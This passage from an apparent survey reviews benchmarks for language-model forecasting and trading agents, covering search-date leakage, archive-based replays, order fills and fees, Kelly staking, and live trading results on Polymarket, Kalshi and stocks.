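Tao and colleagues used the recordings to test date filters directly. For each of 60 settled questions, they repeated two of the original queries with each service's filter set to the time of the last recording. A language model that knew the outcomes counted the questions for which the results almost stated the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from the original Tavily results and from the new ones.

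| Evidence | Questions with the outcome revealed | Brier score of Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded at the time | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, filtered later | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, filtered later | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered later | 92% | 0.080 |

The recorded results have nonzero scores because some outcomes were nearly certain beforehand, for example when a review score had already passed the threshold, and because the checker raised some false alarms. Parallel is missing because its filter can only select pages published after a given date.

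Exa's date filter removed every result dated after the limit but let through undated ones, which made up 61% of its results. Serper's filter still returned some results dated after the limit, and Tavily attached no verifiable dates.

A score of 0.080 would have made Gemini 3.8 Flash look much better than the market, whose prices scored 0.176 over the whole batch. The improvements with Tavily and Exa were statistically significant, but the smaller improvement with Serper was not.

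### How the models compared with the market

Every model did worse than the market when using the recorded evidence. Of the 150 questions, 144 had settled normally in time for scoring. The table gives Brier scores at the last state before each event, using Tavily's results.

| Forecaster | Without evidence | With recorded evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
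| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (not ranked) | 0.266 | 0.208 |
| Market price | – | 0.176 |

The market's prices had scored 0.215 when collection began, so after up to two weeks of news, the best ranked model was about as accurate as the market had been on the first day. Combining the models did not help much. Their average forecast scored 0.219, and a blend that gave the market 80% of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone.

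The models nearly matched the market on ordinary sports contracts, such as match winners and point totals. Almost all of their shortfall against the market came from other questions, especially those about album sales, review scores and awards. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week units. Market prices implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the first-week total was 61,000.

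Tao and colleagues examined the 111 states in which the models trailed the market by more than 0.1. They attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had not seen as to misreading. Gemini 3.8 Flash made these judgments knowing the outcomes, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

Some models did misread the evidence. One contract required more than 225 ships to pass through the Panama Canal in a week, and traffic limits allowed at most 226. Every model had this information, yet three put the chance between 43% and 60%, while the market put it at 6%.

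### The search service and the agent's notes

Because the evidence is fixed, a tester can change one part of the agent at a time. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model, switching the search service changed the Brier score by up to 0.043, from 0.212 with Parallel to 0.255 with Serper. The four ranked models differed by only 0.027 on the same evidence.

Most of the difference between services comes from Serper, and most of the difference between models comes from Claude Sonnet 5. Without these two, the services are within 0.006 of each other and the models within 0.003, so the results don't show that the service usually matters more than the model. Claude Sonnet 5 also came close to the other models when all four used Exa's results, so its low rank with Tavily partly reflects the evidence it received. In one case, it mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for reports on the upcoming match.

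Tao and colleagues also varied what Gemini 3.8 Flash carried from one state to the next. Its final Brier score was 0.218 with its usual notes, 0.227 when it reread all the earlier evidence, and 0.230 without any memory. The score was worst, at 0.249, when the model could search the earlier evidence by keyword. Rereading used about twice as many input tokens as keeping notes (19.5 million against 9.5 million).

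Notes mainly made the forecasts steadier. Between states, the forecast probability moved by 0.045 on average with notes and by 0.084 without memory. These moves went in the same direction as the market 59% of the time with notes, but only half the time without memory, which is no better than chance. The jumps without memory could lead a trading agent to pay the spread to enter and leave positions for no good reason.

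Notes can also preserve a mistake. Before Norway's central bank made its September decision, the agents kept emphasizing lower inflation in their notes. All four models lowered their estimated probability of a rate increase while the market's estimate went up, and the bank raised rates.

### Trading on the recorded evidence

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall can still make money if it is more accurate on the trades it makes. Tao and colleagues first tested a simple rule that bought $1 of the side favored by a model's forecast whenever the forecast differed from the price by more than 0.05. Selling at the next state lost between 10.9 and 13.8 cents per dollar across the four models, and three of the four losses were statistically significant. Prices tended to move away from the models' forecasts. Holding until settlement lost between 3.7 and 5.7 cents per dollar, which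 could be due to chance.

In the trading mode, Gemini 3.8 Flash saw the market's quotes and its own position, and could buy, hold or close at each state. It made 177 trades and lost 5.4 cents per dollar staked, but the 95% interval includes gains of up to 19.1 cents, so the result does not rule out a profit.

The model's forecasts improved when it was shown the market price. On average, they moved about halfway toward the price, and they seldom copied it outright. The model's Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's. A good score with the price visible partly reflects the market's skill, so testers also need results with the price hidden.

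### Hindcast and its Reddit archive

Testers who record searches must plan to do so before the events take place. An archive of dated material lets them choose questions after the events, provided that nobody has changed the material since. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, July 2026) uses monthly snapshots of Reddit. Its archive covers 20 communities from January 2024 to January 2026 and contains about 221,000 posts and 18 million comments. Each post and comment has an exact creation time, and the database returns only those written before the agent's cutoff.

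The questions are 216 settled Polymarket contracts, 106 of which resolved Yes. The cutoff for evidence is the day before a contract closed or January 31, 2026, when the archive ends, whichever came first. An agent starts with a few searches, opens promising discussions and looks through their authors' earlier posts. It then notes what information is still missing and searches again, usually for up to three rounds, before giving a probability. Each model also makes a forecast without the archive, to measure what the evidence added.

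Ye and colleagues tested nine open-weight models five times each: Qwen3 (4B, 8B and 32B), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Ministral 8B, and a 7B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The archive improved the Brier scores of all but the last, which worsened from 0.256 to 0.318. Ye and colleagues think that model's long reasoning left too little room for the evidence. Qwen3-32B had the best result, improving from 0.234 to 0.179, and Gemma 3 27B improved from 0.214 to 0.184.

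The archive helped most with sports and awards, where people discuss relevant facts in advance. It did the most harm on entertainment. Most of those contracts were about whether a particular song would reach number one on the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved No. The models usually predicted No without the archive, but with it they found fans' excitement and treated it as evidence for Yes.

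To keep models from relying on memory, Ye and colleagues used only models older than the period the contracts come from. Testing a newer model would require newer contracts and an archive that extends later. With the current archive, a contract closing in October 2026 would come with evidence that is nine months old.

The choice of contracts is a more serious weakness. Before the test, Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-32B search the archive for evidence supporting the side that had won, and they kept only contracts for which it found strong support. A trader cannot choose contracts this way, because the winning side is still unknown. As Wang and colleagues point out, this filter favors questions that the archive already answers. The results show that small models can use a helpful archive, but probably overstate how much Reddit would help with a contract chosen at random.

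### FutureSim and its stream of news

Hindcast gives the agent one cutoff per question. FutureSim, published in May 2026, replays the news one day at a time, and the agent decides which forecasts to revise. The news comes from Common Crawl, which stores web pages with the date each was captured. The replay starts on December 24, 2025 with 7.1 million articles, and another 244,000 arrive over the next three months.

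All 330 questions are open from the start and close between January 1 and March 28, 2026. The agent must come up with its own answers instead of choosing from a list. For a question such as who will become Nepal's next prime minister, it names up to five people and gives each a probability. When the agent asks for the next day, the harness adds that day's articles and reveals the answers to any questions that have closed. The agent can use these answers to improve later forecasts.

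The agent has no access to the web and can open only articles dated up to the current day of the replay. The search tool uses a model that finished training in mid-2025 to rank articles by meaning, so the ranking cannot reflect the events of 2026.

Goel and colleagues score the forecasts with a variant of the Brier score in which higher is better. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors over the outcomes the agent names and the correct outcome. A certain and correct forecast scores 1, making no forecast scores 0, and a certain but wrong forecast scores −1. If an agent gives the correct team a probability of 0.55 and two other teams 0.25 and 0.10, its score is 1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725.

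GPT-5.5 did best, and its top answer was correct for about 25% of the questions. The other models were Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus. The last three scored below zero in their standard harnesses, which is worse than making no forecasts. They scored above zero in a harness that added structured notes and guidance on which questions to update first.

Goel and colleagues ran two further tests to measure how well GPT-5.5 used the news. Its accuracy in the replay was 24.8%. This fell to 17.9% when they stopped new articles from arriving after the first day, and rose to 31.2% when they asked it each question afresh one day before the answer was known. The agent in the replay had the same articles by then but had not made full use of them.

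Agents also had trouble abandoning bad forecasts. In another test, all five models started from Qwen3.6 Plus's initial forecasts, which scored below zero. None reached zero by the end of March, even though they received their poor results as questions closed.

Some of the questions were also trading on Polymarket. GPT-5.5 moved toward the correct answer on the Super Bowl before the market did, but it did much worse than the market on the Grammy awards. These individual cases are weak evidence of whether it could have traded profitably.

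To limit how much the models could answer from memory, Goel and colleagues used only questions that closed after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. GPT-5.5's stated cutoff is December 2025 and the first questions closed on January 1, so there was almost no margin for that model.

Goel and colleagues also had to make sure that the answers were not already public. A language model wrote the questions from Al Jazeera articles that contained the answers, but an answer may have been public before the article's date. One question asked which country a health agency would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. GPT-5.5 with web search found that news from November 2025 already pointed to Mexico, so they removed the question.

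### Combining an archive with today's web

Wang and colleagues combine both kinds of source in FABench, published in October 2026. Their agents search an archive of 20 million news pages captured before July 1, 2026, together with Wikipedia articles as they stood on that date. They also search today's web, but a language model first checks every page for later information. Unlike Chai and colleagues' checker, this model is given neither the question nor the answer, so it cannot favor or suppress evidence for the correct outcome. It withheld 16% of the pages in runs that used only the web.

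Eight models answered 287 questions posed as of July 1. They were graded on a rescaled Brier score, where a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.3 without search, 57.6 with the archive and 58.4 with both sources. Across the eight models, the archive alone produced about four fifths of the gain from using both sources. Nothing in the archive postdates the cutoff, so leakage is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

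On 54 FABench questions linked to Polymarket, six of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. This may not conflict with ForecastGym, where every model trailed the market, because FABench used different questions and some stronger models, and its agents chose their own searches and could make up to 100 tool calls per question. Fifty-four questions are also too few to show that any model is better than the market.

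Most of the eight models came out after July 1, so their release dates do not rule out memory of the outcomes. Wang and colleagues rely on the models' training cutoffs, which all fall before that date, and note that the best score without search was only 55.0.

### What fixed evidence leaves out

In ForecastGym, a language model chose the search queries during collection, and the agents that later read the recorded results could not run follow-up searches. A public fact missing from the evidence was the most common cause of the largest gaps between the agents and the market. Often another search service had returned that fact, or the query-writing model had never looked for it. Part of the agents' deficit therefore comes from the recording, and an agent that ran its own searches might have done better or worse. Testing a new search method requires collecting results live again.

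An agent can run new queries on an archive, but it can find only what the archive contains. Reddit has little on regional politics or smaller companies. Goel and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 lagged slightly behind the market on Nepal's next prime minister, and they blame the lack of social media posts in their archive. In FABench, adding access to today's web helped most with questions on technology, health and culture. The decisive sources for such questions are often company and regulator web pages, which a news archive may lack.

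ForecastGym has so far published only one batch, which covers two weeks in September 2026 and is mostly about sports and culture. Its 144 scored questions are too few to distinguish between GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose scores differ by 0.003. Models released since then can't be added to the ranking until there are new batches.

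## Order fills, fees and stake sizes

An agent can forecast correctly and still lose money, because its profit also depends on the price it pays, the fee and the size of its stake. Suppose a Yes contract on Kalshi has a bid of 48 cents and an ask of 52, and an agent correctly estimates a 55% chance of Yes. The contract is then worth 55 cents on average, and the agent's expected gain depends on how the harness fills its order.

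### The middle price, the ask and the fee

The harness most favorable to the agent fills orders halfway between the bid and the ask. Suppose the bid is 48 cents, the ask is 52 cents, and the agent values the contract at 55 cents. The harness lets the agent buy at 50 cents, for an expected gain of 5 cents. To buy immediately from an actual seller, the agent would have to pay 52 cents, and its expected gain would be 3 cents.

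Kalshi also charges takers a fee on each contract:

Taker fee = 0.07 × price × (1 − price)

At 52 cents the fee is 0.07 × 0.52 × 0.48 ≈ $0.0175, or 1.75 cents. The expected gain is 55 − 52 − 1.75 = 1.25 cents, a quarter of the gain at the middle price. If the ask were 54 cents, the agent would lose about 0.7 cents per contract on average, even though its forecast was right and above the price.

Kalshi charges nothing at settlement, but an agent that sells early pays a second fee. If it buys a contract at 52 cents and immediately sells it at 48, it loses 4 cents to the spread and 3.5 cents to fees. InGame (2026), a website that compares prediction markets, reports typical spreads of 1 to 2 cents in busy markets and 5 to 10 cents or more in thin ones, where the spread costs more than the fee.

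InGame, which last verified Kalshi's fees on September 1, 2026, gives the same formula, with half the rate for contracts on the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indexes. The full fee peaks at 1.75 cents for a 50-cent contract and falls to 0.63 cents at both 10 and 90 cents. As a share of the price, it is much higher for long shots, at 6.3% for a 10-cent contract compared with 0.7% for a 90-cent one.

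Fees for makers are less uniform. InGame reports that makers pay a quarter of the taker fee, but Kalshi's help page *Fees* says the fees apply only in certain markets and only to orders that fill. Allium's data-service documentation, *Series Fee Changes*, treats a maker fee of zero as standard. The fees also change over time. *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that on August 21, 2026, Kalshi began charging makers half the taker rate on most parlays, which are contracts that pay only if several events all happen. A replay should therefore use the fee that applied to each market on the date being replayed.

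Rounding matters for very small orders. Under a 2022 fee schedule, Kalshi rounded the fee for each order up to the next cent. It now rounds up to the next hundredth of a cent, according to its *Fee Rounding* rules, but some accounts hold balances only in whole cents. A trader with such an account pays a 2-cent fee for one contract at 52 cents, and $1.75 for 100 contracts bought at once. Rounding reduces the agent's expected gain on the single contract from 1.25 cents to 1 cent.

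### Waiting in the queue

An agent can avoid paying the ask by posting its own offer to buy at 48 cents and waiting. If someone accepts, the agent's expected gain seems to be 7 cents before any maker fee.

The simulator by Arora and Malpani has a mode for such orders. A new order joins the queue behind the contracts already on display at its price, and the simulator uses the recorded trades to decide when the order fills. Suppose 200 contracts are waiting at 48 cents and the agent bids for 10 more. If people then sell 150 contracts at that price, the agent gets none, but it gets all 10 once total sales reach 210. A cruder harness might fill the order as soon as any trade happens at 48 cents. The queue is still an approximation, because traders ahead of the agent may cancel their orders, and the trade records don't show cancellations.

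A maker is also more likely to get a fill when the contract has become a bad purchase. Suppose news is about to move the true chance of Yes to either 40% or 70%, with equal probability. The agent's forecast of 55% is correct beforehand, and it has bid 48 cents. If the news is bad, holders sell and the agent pays 48 cents for a contract now worth 40. If the news is good, nobody sells at 48 and the order goes unfilled. Each fill therefore loses 8 cents on average. A harness that fills maker orders at random would leave out this loss.

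### Orders that a real market would not fill

A recorded order book does not change in response to the agent's trades. In the example from Bürgi and colleagues, 105 inflation contracts were on offer at 32 cents. If an agent bought them all in a live market, the next buyer would have to pay 33 cents. Other traders might also suspect that the agent knew something and raise their prices.

In the recording, nobody bought those 105 contracts, so the next snapshot still contains them. A simple simulator would let the agent buy them a second time. A more careful one would remove them, but would need an assumption about how soon another seller would have appeared. Arora and Malpani acknowledge that their simulator does not model other traders' reactions, delays in placing orders, or exchange-specific rules on whose order comes first.

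Paper trading has a similar problem even though its prices are live. By the time a real order arrives, the offer may have gone or may be too small. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Raven-Agent, which traded on Polymarket with real money, using orders that the exchange cancels unless it can fill them completely and at once. Of 44 trades that were ready to execute, the archive has matching fills for only 18. A harness that assumes every order fills would have counted all 44. Wang and colleagues don't explain the 26 unmatched trades, some of which may have filled but lack a matching record.

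### How fill rules change a ranking

If worse fills lowered every agent's return equally, the ranking would stay the same. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested whether the ranking changes by running twelve trading policies on identical artificial price paths under six sets of fill rules.

Five policies used language models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. At each step, the model received recent prices and volumes and its portfolio, and gave each asset a signal between −1 and 1. A shared program turned the signals into trades. The other seven policies were simple rules, such as buying and holding, following recent price moves, or allocating money at random.

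Each run started with $100,000 and involved two assets and twelve decisions. Xue simulated calm markets, volatile markets and markets with sudden jumps, with ten random price paths for each. Because a computer generated the paths, no model could have seen them in training.

The near-ideal setting filled every order immediately and completely, close to the closing price. In the others, the price for a buyer was:

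Price paid = closing price × (1 + half the spread + 0.0002 + k × order's share of volume + 0.1 × price range)

The price range is the gap between the high and the low for that step, divided by the closing price. The constant k, which sets how much a large order moves the price, was 0.15, or 0.30 in the harsh setting. For a $100 asset with a spread of 0.20% and a $2 gap between the high and the low, half the spread adds 10 cents, the fixed cost adds 2 cents and the price range adds 20 cents. An order for 350 shares out of a million adds only half a cent, so the buyer pays about $100.33.

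Xue ranked the policies by Sharpe ratio and measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of policies that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in the opposite order, with a correction for ties. It ranges from −1 for fully reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The last column shows agreement with the near-ideal ranking in volatile markets.

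| Setting | Delay in steps | Largest share of volume | Spread | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal | 0 | No limit | None | – |
| Default | 1 | 5% | None | 0.21 |
| Wide spread | 1 | 5% | 0.20% | 0.39 |
| Long delay | 3 | 5% | None | 0.58 |
| Low volume limit | 1 | 1% | None | 0.27 |
| Harsh | 3 | 1% | 0.20% | 0.52 |

Among the twelve policies, switching from near-ideal to default fills reversed the order of 26 of the 66 pairs in volatile markets, but only 6 in calm markets, where the agreement between the two rankings was 0.82. With near-ideal fills in volatile markets, simple rules took the first five places, and random allocation ranked above all five language models. With default fills in the same markets, GLM-5 rose from sixth to first and DeepSeek V4 Pro from ninth to second, and four of the top five policies used language models.

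Neither ranking is enough to tell which group trades better. The Sharpe ratios had wide, overlapping uncertainty ranges, and each came from only twelve returns, so one delayed order can change the series considerably. Rankings by total return were steadier, with an agreement of 0.70 in volatile markets. The agreement of 0.21 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52.

The rule-based policies also traded somewhat more often than the models, so costs and delays affected them differently. But a policy's own fill rate and trading costs explained less than 2% of its change in rank. A tester therefore can't correct a ranking by subtracting estimated costs from each score, and has to rerun the whole test under the other fill rules.

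The effect was much smaller in broader tests. With eleven of the policies and ten assets instead of two, agreement between the near-ideal and default rankings was 0.85. Xue also ran the seven simple rules on real prices of eight exchange-traded funds and bitcoin from 2022 and 2025, and agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Fill rules seem to matter most in short tests where the leaders are close together.

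### How much to stake

An agent that has found a good trade still has to decide how much of its account to risk. The Kelly stake, which John Kelly derived in 1956, is the share that makes the account grow fastest in the long run.

Let c be the full cost of a contract, p the probability that it pays $1, and f the share of the account that the agent stakes. For every dollar in its account, the agent buys f/c contracts. If the contract pays, that dollar becomes 1 − f + f/c. If not, it becomes 1 − f. Gains and losses multiply from one bet to the next, so the long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these two results:

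g(f) = p ln(1 − f + f/c) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Growth is fastest where a slightly larger stake would add as much through wins as it takes away through losses:

p(1 − c) / (c + f(1 − c)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f = (p − c) / (1 − c)

If p is no higher than c, the agent should not buy.

In the opening example, the agent estimates a 55% probability and pays 52 cents. Without the fee, it should stake 0.03 / 0.48 = 6.25% of its account. The fee raises the cost to 53.75 cents and lowers the stake to 0.0125 / 0.4625, or about 2.7%. For a $10,000 account, the stake falls from $625 to about $270.

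This difference matters even though the fee is small. An agent that stakes 2.7% of its account on each of many such trades grows the account by about 0.03% per bet in the long run. If it overlooks the fee and stakes 6.25%, the account shrinks by about 0.02% per bet. If it calculates its stake from the middle price, it stakes 10% and the account shrinks by about 0.2% per bet. Each contract still has a positive expected gain, but at the larger stakes the wins don't make up for the losses over time.

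### Losing money on the right side

A wrong probability has the same effect as a wrong cost. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a sports-betting benchmark that rewards growth in the logarithm of the account, give a formula for an agent that calculates its Kelly stake from its own belief. It assumes fair odds, meaning that the prices of Yes and No add up to $1 and there are no fees:

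Growth per bet = D(truth‖market) − D(truth‖belief)

D measures how far one probability is from another. For an event with two outcomes, it is:

D(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This measure is zero when a and b are equal. The agent's account grows only if its belief is closer to the truth by this measure than the market price is.

Suppose the market price is 50 cents, the true probability is 60%, and the agent believes 70%. The agent is right that Yes is underpriced. It stakes (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 40% of its account, which grows by 40% if Yes wins and shrinks by 40% if No wins. The formula gives 0.0201 − 0.0226 = −0.0024, a loss of about 0.24% per bet. After 100 such bets, with the expected 60 wins and 40 losses, the account would be down about 22%.

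The Brier score doesn't reveal this problem, because the agent and the market are both 10 points from the truth and so have the same expected score, 0.25. An agent that correctly estimated the probability at 60% would stake 20% of its account and grow it by about 2% per bet.

Bettors who don't fully trust their estimates often stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. In this example, half the Kelly stake is 20%, which happens to be the correct amount. A quarter is 10% and would still produce growth of about 1.5% per bet. Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter, who used computer models to bet on horse races in Hong Kong, staked a fraction of the Kelly amount and also limited his bets because they moved the odds. He also blended the model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, which would reduce the kind of overconfidence in the example.

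### The same forecasts with different trading rules

In a July 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tested how much trading rules matter by changing them while keeping the forecasts fixed. They used prices and probabilities that Raven-Agent had saved while trading on Polymarket, including those from a run on March 20, 2026. They do not name the language model behind the forecasts.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329 on settled contracts, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Wang and colleagues replayed them with five policies. They assumed each position was held until settlement, or valued it at the market price if the event was still open.

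| Policy | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract that looked cheap | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Same contracts, larger stakes where the forecast was further from the price | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 where the gap was above 5 points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| Raven's filters, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
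| Raven's filters, a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The second policy risked the same $580 in total as the first but lost $322 instead of $62. It put the most money where the forecast disagreed most with the market, and those forecasts tended to be the forecaster's worst mistakes.

Raven's filters rejected trades with old market data, low confidence, few contracts on offer or too much money already in the same event. The 16 contracts they removed had lost $42 on $160, or 26%. The full system can also rank trades by how quickly they are expected to pay:

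Score = (belief / price − 1) × 30 / days to settlement

A 50-cent contract that the agent values at 55 cents scores 0.30 if it settles in 10 days. One that it values at 60 cents scores 0.10 if it settles in 60 days, because the money is tied up for longer. Fixed limits on individual trades, total exposure and losses are set outside the model's instructions, so the model cannot override them.

A trade from March 20 shows why the limits matter. Contracts against crude oil reaching $100 by the end of the month cost 34.6 cents, and the agent estimated an 82% chance that they would pay out. The full Kelly stake would have been 72.5% of the account, and a quarter of that was 18.1%. The agent also noted that the best bid and ask did not match the price it was using, so the contracts may not have been available at 34.6 cents.

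The first two policies are good evidence that staking more on bigger disagreements can be disastrous with a weak forecaster. The evidence for Raven's profit is weaker because it comes from 42 trades, some on related events, and the interval treats them as independent. The replay also assumes fills that the live record doesn't confirm. Wang and colleagues added 90 trades from an earlier period, and with $10 stakes the combined 132 trades returned 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. They couldn't test the Kelly stakes on the larger set because the earlier account was about a hundred times bigger.

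### Training a model to be right more often

Better forecasts don't necessarily fix the problem if training rewards the wrong kind of accuracy. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict whether bitcoin would rise, fall or stay about level the next day, using daily prices, trading volume and technical indicators. They trained it first on correct answers from past data, then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for following the answer format.

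The trained model predicted the right category more often than the original but earned a lower return in simulated trading. Wang and colleagues cite a return of −14.8% for the most accurate version. The reward was the same whether the price moved by 2% or 10%, so training gave no extra weight to the days with the largest moves, which affect returns most. An agent that gains 1% on each of four days and loses 6% on the fifth is right 80% of the time but loses about 2% overall.

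Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had a better result on event contracts in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on recent prediction-market questions and news headlines, and it matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1. They estimated a return of over 10% in a simulation of Polymarket trading. Event contracts suit this kind of training better than daily bitcoin moves because the payoff is fixed at $1 and a trader can compare an accurate probability directly with the price.

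## Live trading in stocks and cryptocurrencies

A live run needs no training cutoff, page checker or archive to hide the outcome, because the outcome has not happened yet. However, a newer model cannot be tested live on the same days. Most models also run on their developers' servers, and a developer can update or withdraw a model during a run or soon after. Another tester may then be unable to run the same agent, even in a new month. Many live benchmarks use real-time prices but only simulate the trades.

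### LiveTradeBench

LiveTradeBench (Yu et al., 2025) gave each model two accounts of simulated money, one with $1,000 for US stocks and one with $500 for Polymarket.

At each step, the harness shows the agent its holdings, past allocations and return so far, along with current prices, a short price history and recent news. The stock account can hold cash and shares in 15 large US companies, including Apple, Nvidia, Walmart and Coca-Cola. The Polymarket account covers ten contracts on questions such as whether the US would enter a recession in 2025. The news comes from Google News and covers the previous three days, so the agent sees current prices but no news from the same day.

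The agent replies with a weight for each asset, and the weights must add up to 1. It cannot borrow money. On Polymarket it may hold either Yes or No on a question, but not both. The harness then revalues the account at the new prices and sets each holding:

New units of an asset = account value × its weight / new price

Suppose a $500 account holds 300 Yes contracts at 50 cents and $350 in cash, and the agent chooses to put 60% in Yes. If the price has risen to 60 cents by the next step, the account is worth 300 × $0.60 + $350 = $530. The harness sets the holding to $530 × 0.6 / $0.60 = 530 contracts, so the agent buys 230 more. LiveTradeBench leaves out spreads, fees and limits on how many contracts are on offer. If the ask price were 62 cents, this purchase would cost an extra $4.60, almost 1% of the account.

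For example, a prompt from October 21, 2025 listed a US recession contract at 5 cents for Yes and 93 cents for No. Anyone who could buy both at those prices would pay 98 cents for a guaranteed dollar, so the agent probably could not have bought at one or both of them.

The run lasted 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. The table gives the returns of nine of the 21 models.

| Model | US stocks | Polymarket |
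|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.3% | −33.7% |
| o3 | 6.0% | −54.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.3% | −24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Grok-4 | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.7% | −25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | −35.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.8% | −57.6% |
| Median of all 21 | 3.6% | −22.4% |

The other models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Grok-3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and the Instruct version of Qwen3-235B.

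All 21 models made money on stocks, but the results include no comparison with holding shares in the 15 companies, so a rising market may explain most of the gains. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money. Small changes in probability cause large losses there. For example, a contract that falls from 10 cents to 8 loses a fifth of its value. The models' rankings on stocks and on Polymarket were almost unrelated. GPT-4.1 did best on stocks but lost a third of its Polymarket account, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best on Polymarket while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, lost 40%.

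Yu and colleagues also compared the models' returns with their scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.05 for stocks, so higher-rated models had no advantage there. It was −0.38 for Polymarket, which is weak evidence that higher-rated models did worse, because with 21 models a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about 9% of the time.

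Yu and colleagues conclude that models trained for reasoning have no trading advantage either, but their table is less clear. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had the second-best stock return and the second-worst Polymarket return.

Yu and colleagues checked whether the agents were trading at random by recalculating the returns as if each day's holdings had arrived several days late. Polymarket returns fell by about 2 percentage points with longer delays, while stock returns rose by 0.03 points with a two-day delay. They take this as a sign that the agents were reacting to the market. But their formula also drops days from both ends of the run, so a 16-day delay leaves only 18 of the 50 days. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the delay with that of measuring a different period.

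### Agent Market Arena

Yu and colleagues put every model into the same agent design. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) paired each of four designs with each of five models to find out whether the design or the model matters more. Their benchmark, Agent Market Arena, ran live with simulated accounts from August 1 to September 30, 2025. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

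InvestorAgent is a single agent with a memory of its past trades. TradeAgent is a team in which specialist analysts report, researchers debate their views and a trader decides. HedgeFundAgent has 16 sub-agents, some imitating well-known investors such as Ben Graham, and two managers that combine their signals. DeepFundAgent combines news and price patterns with a memory of how its portfolio has changed.

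Once a day, each agent chose to buy, sell or hold each of four assets: Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. The harness multiplied the asset's price change by 1 for buy, −1 for sell and 0 for hold, so selling was a bet that the price would fall. Qian, Peng and colleagues describe hold as keeping the current position, but under this formula, an agent that bought Tesla on Monday and chose to hold on Tuesday would earn nothing on Tuesday, even if the stock rose.

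Qian, Peng and colleagues conclude that an agent's design affects returns more than its model does. Much of this result comes from one design, HedgeFundAgent, which had exactly the same returns with all five models: −29.15% on Tesla, 23.70% on BioMarin, −9.09% on bitcoin and 39.66% on ether. Its volatility and drawdown were also identical across models. They credit the averaging of many sub-agents' signals, but averaging would have had to produce matching results from five models on four assets for two months. A simpler explanation is that the model had little or no influence on this design's trades.

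The published returns make it possible to check how much this matters. The table compares pairs of agents that share a model but differ in design with pairs that share a design but differ in model. The figures are the average gap in return between the two agents in a pair, in percentage points, first for all four designs and then without HedgeFundAgent.

| Asset | Different design | Different model | Different design, without HedgeFundAgent | Different model, without HedgeFundAgent |
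|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 32 | 13 | 28 | 18 |
| BioMarin | 16 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Bitcoin | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Ether | 27 | 8 | 14 | 10 |

With HedgeFundAgent excluded, agent design still matters more than the model on Tesla and ether, but the two matter about equally on BioMarin and bitcoin. Each combination of design and model ran only once. In Wang's stock replays, runs of the same model with different seeds ended about 5 points apart, so gaps of 6 to 8 points may be partly due to chance.

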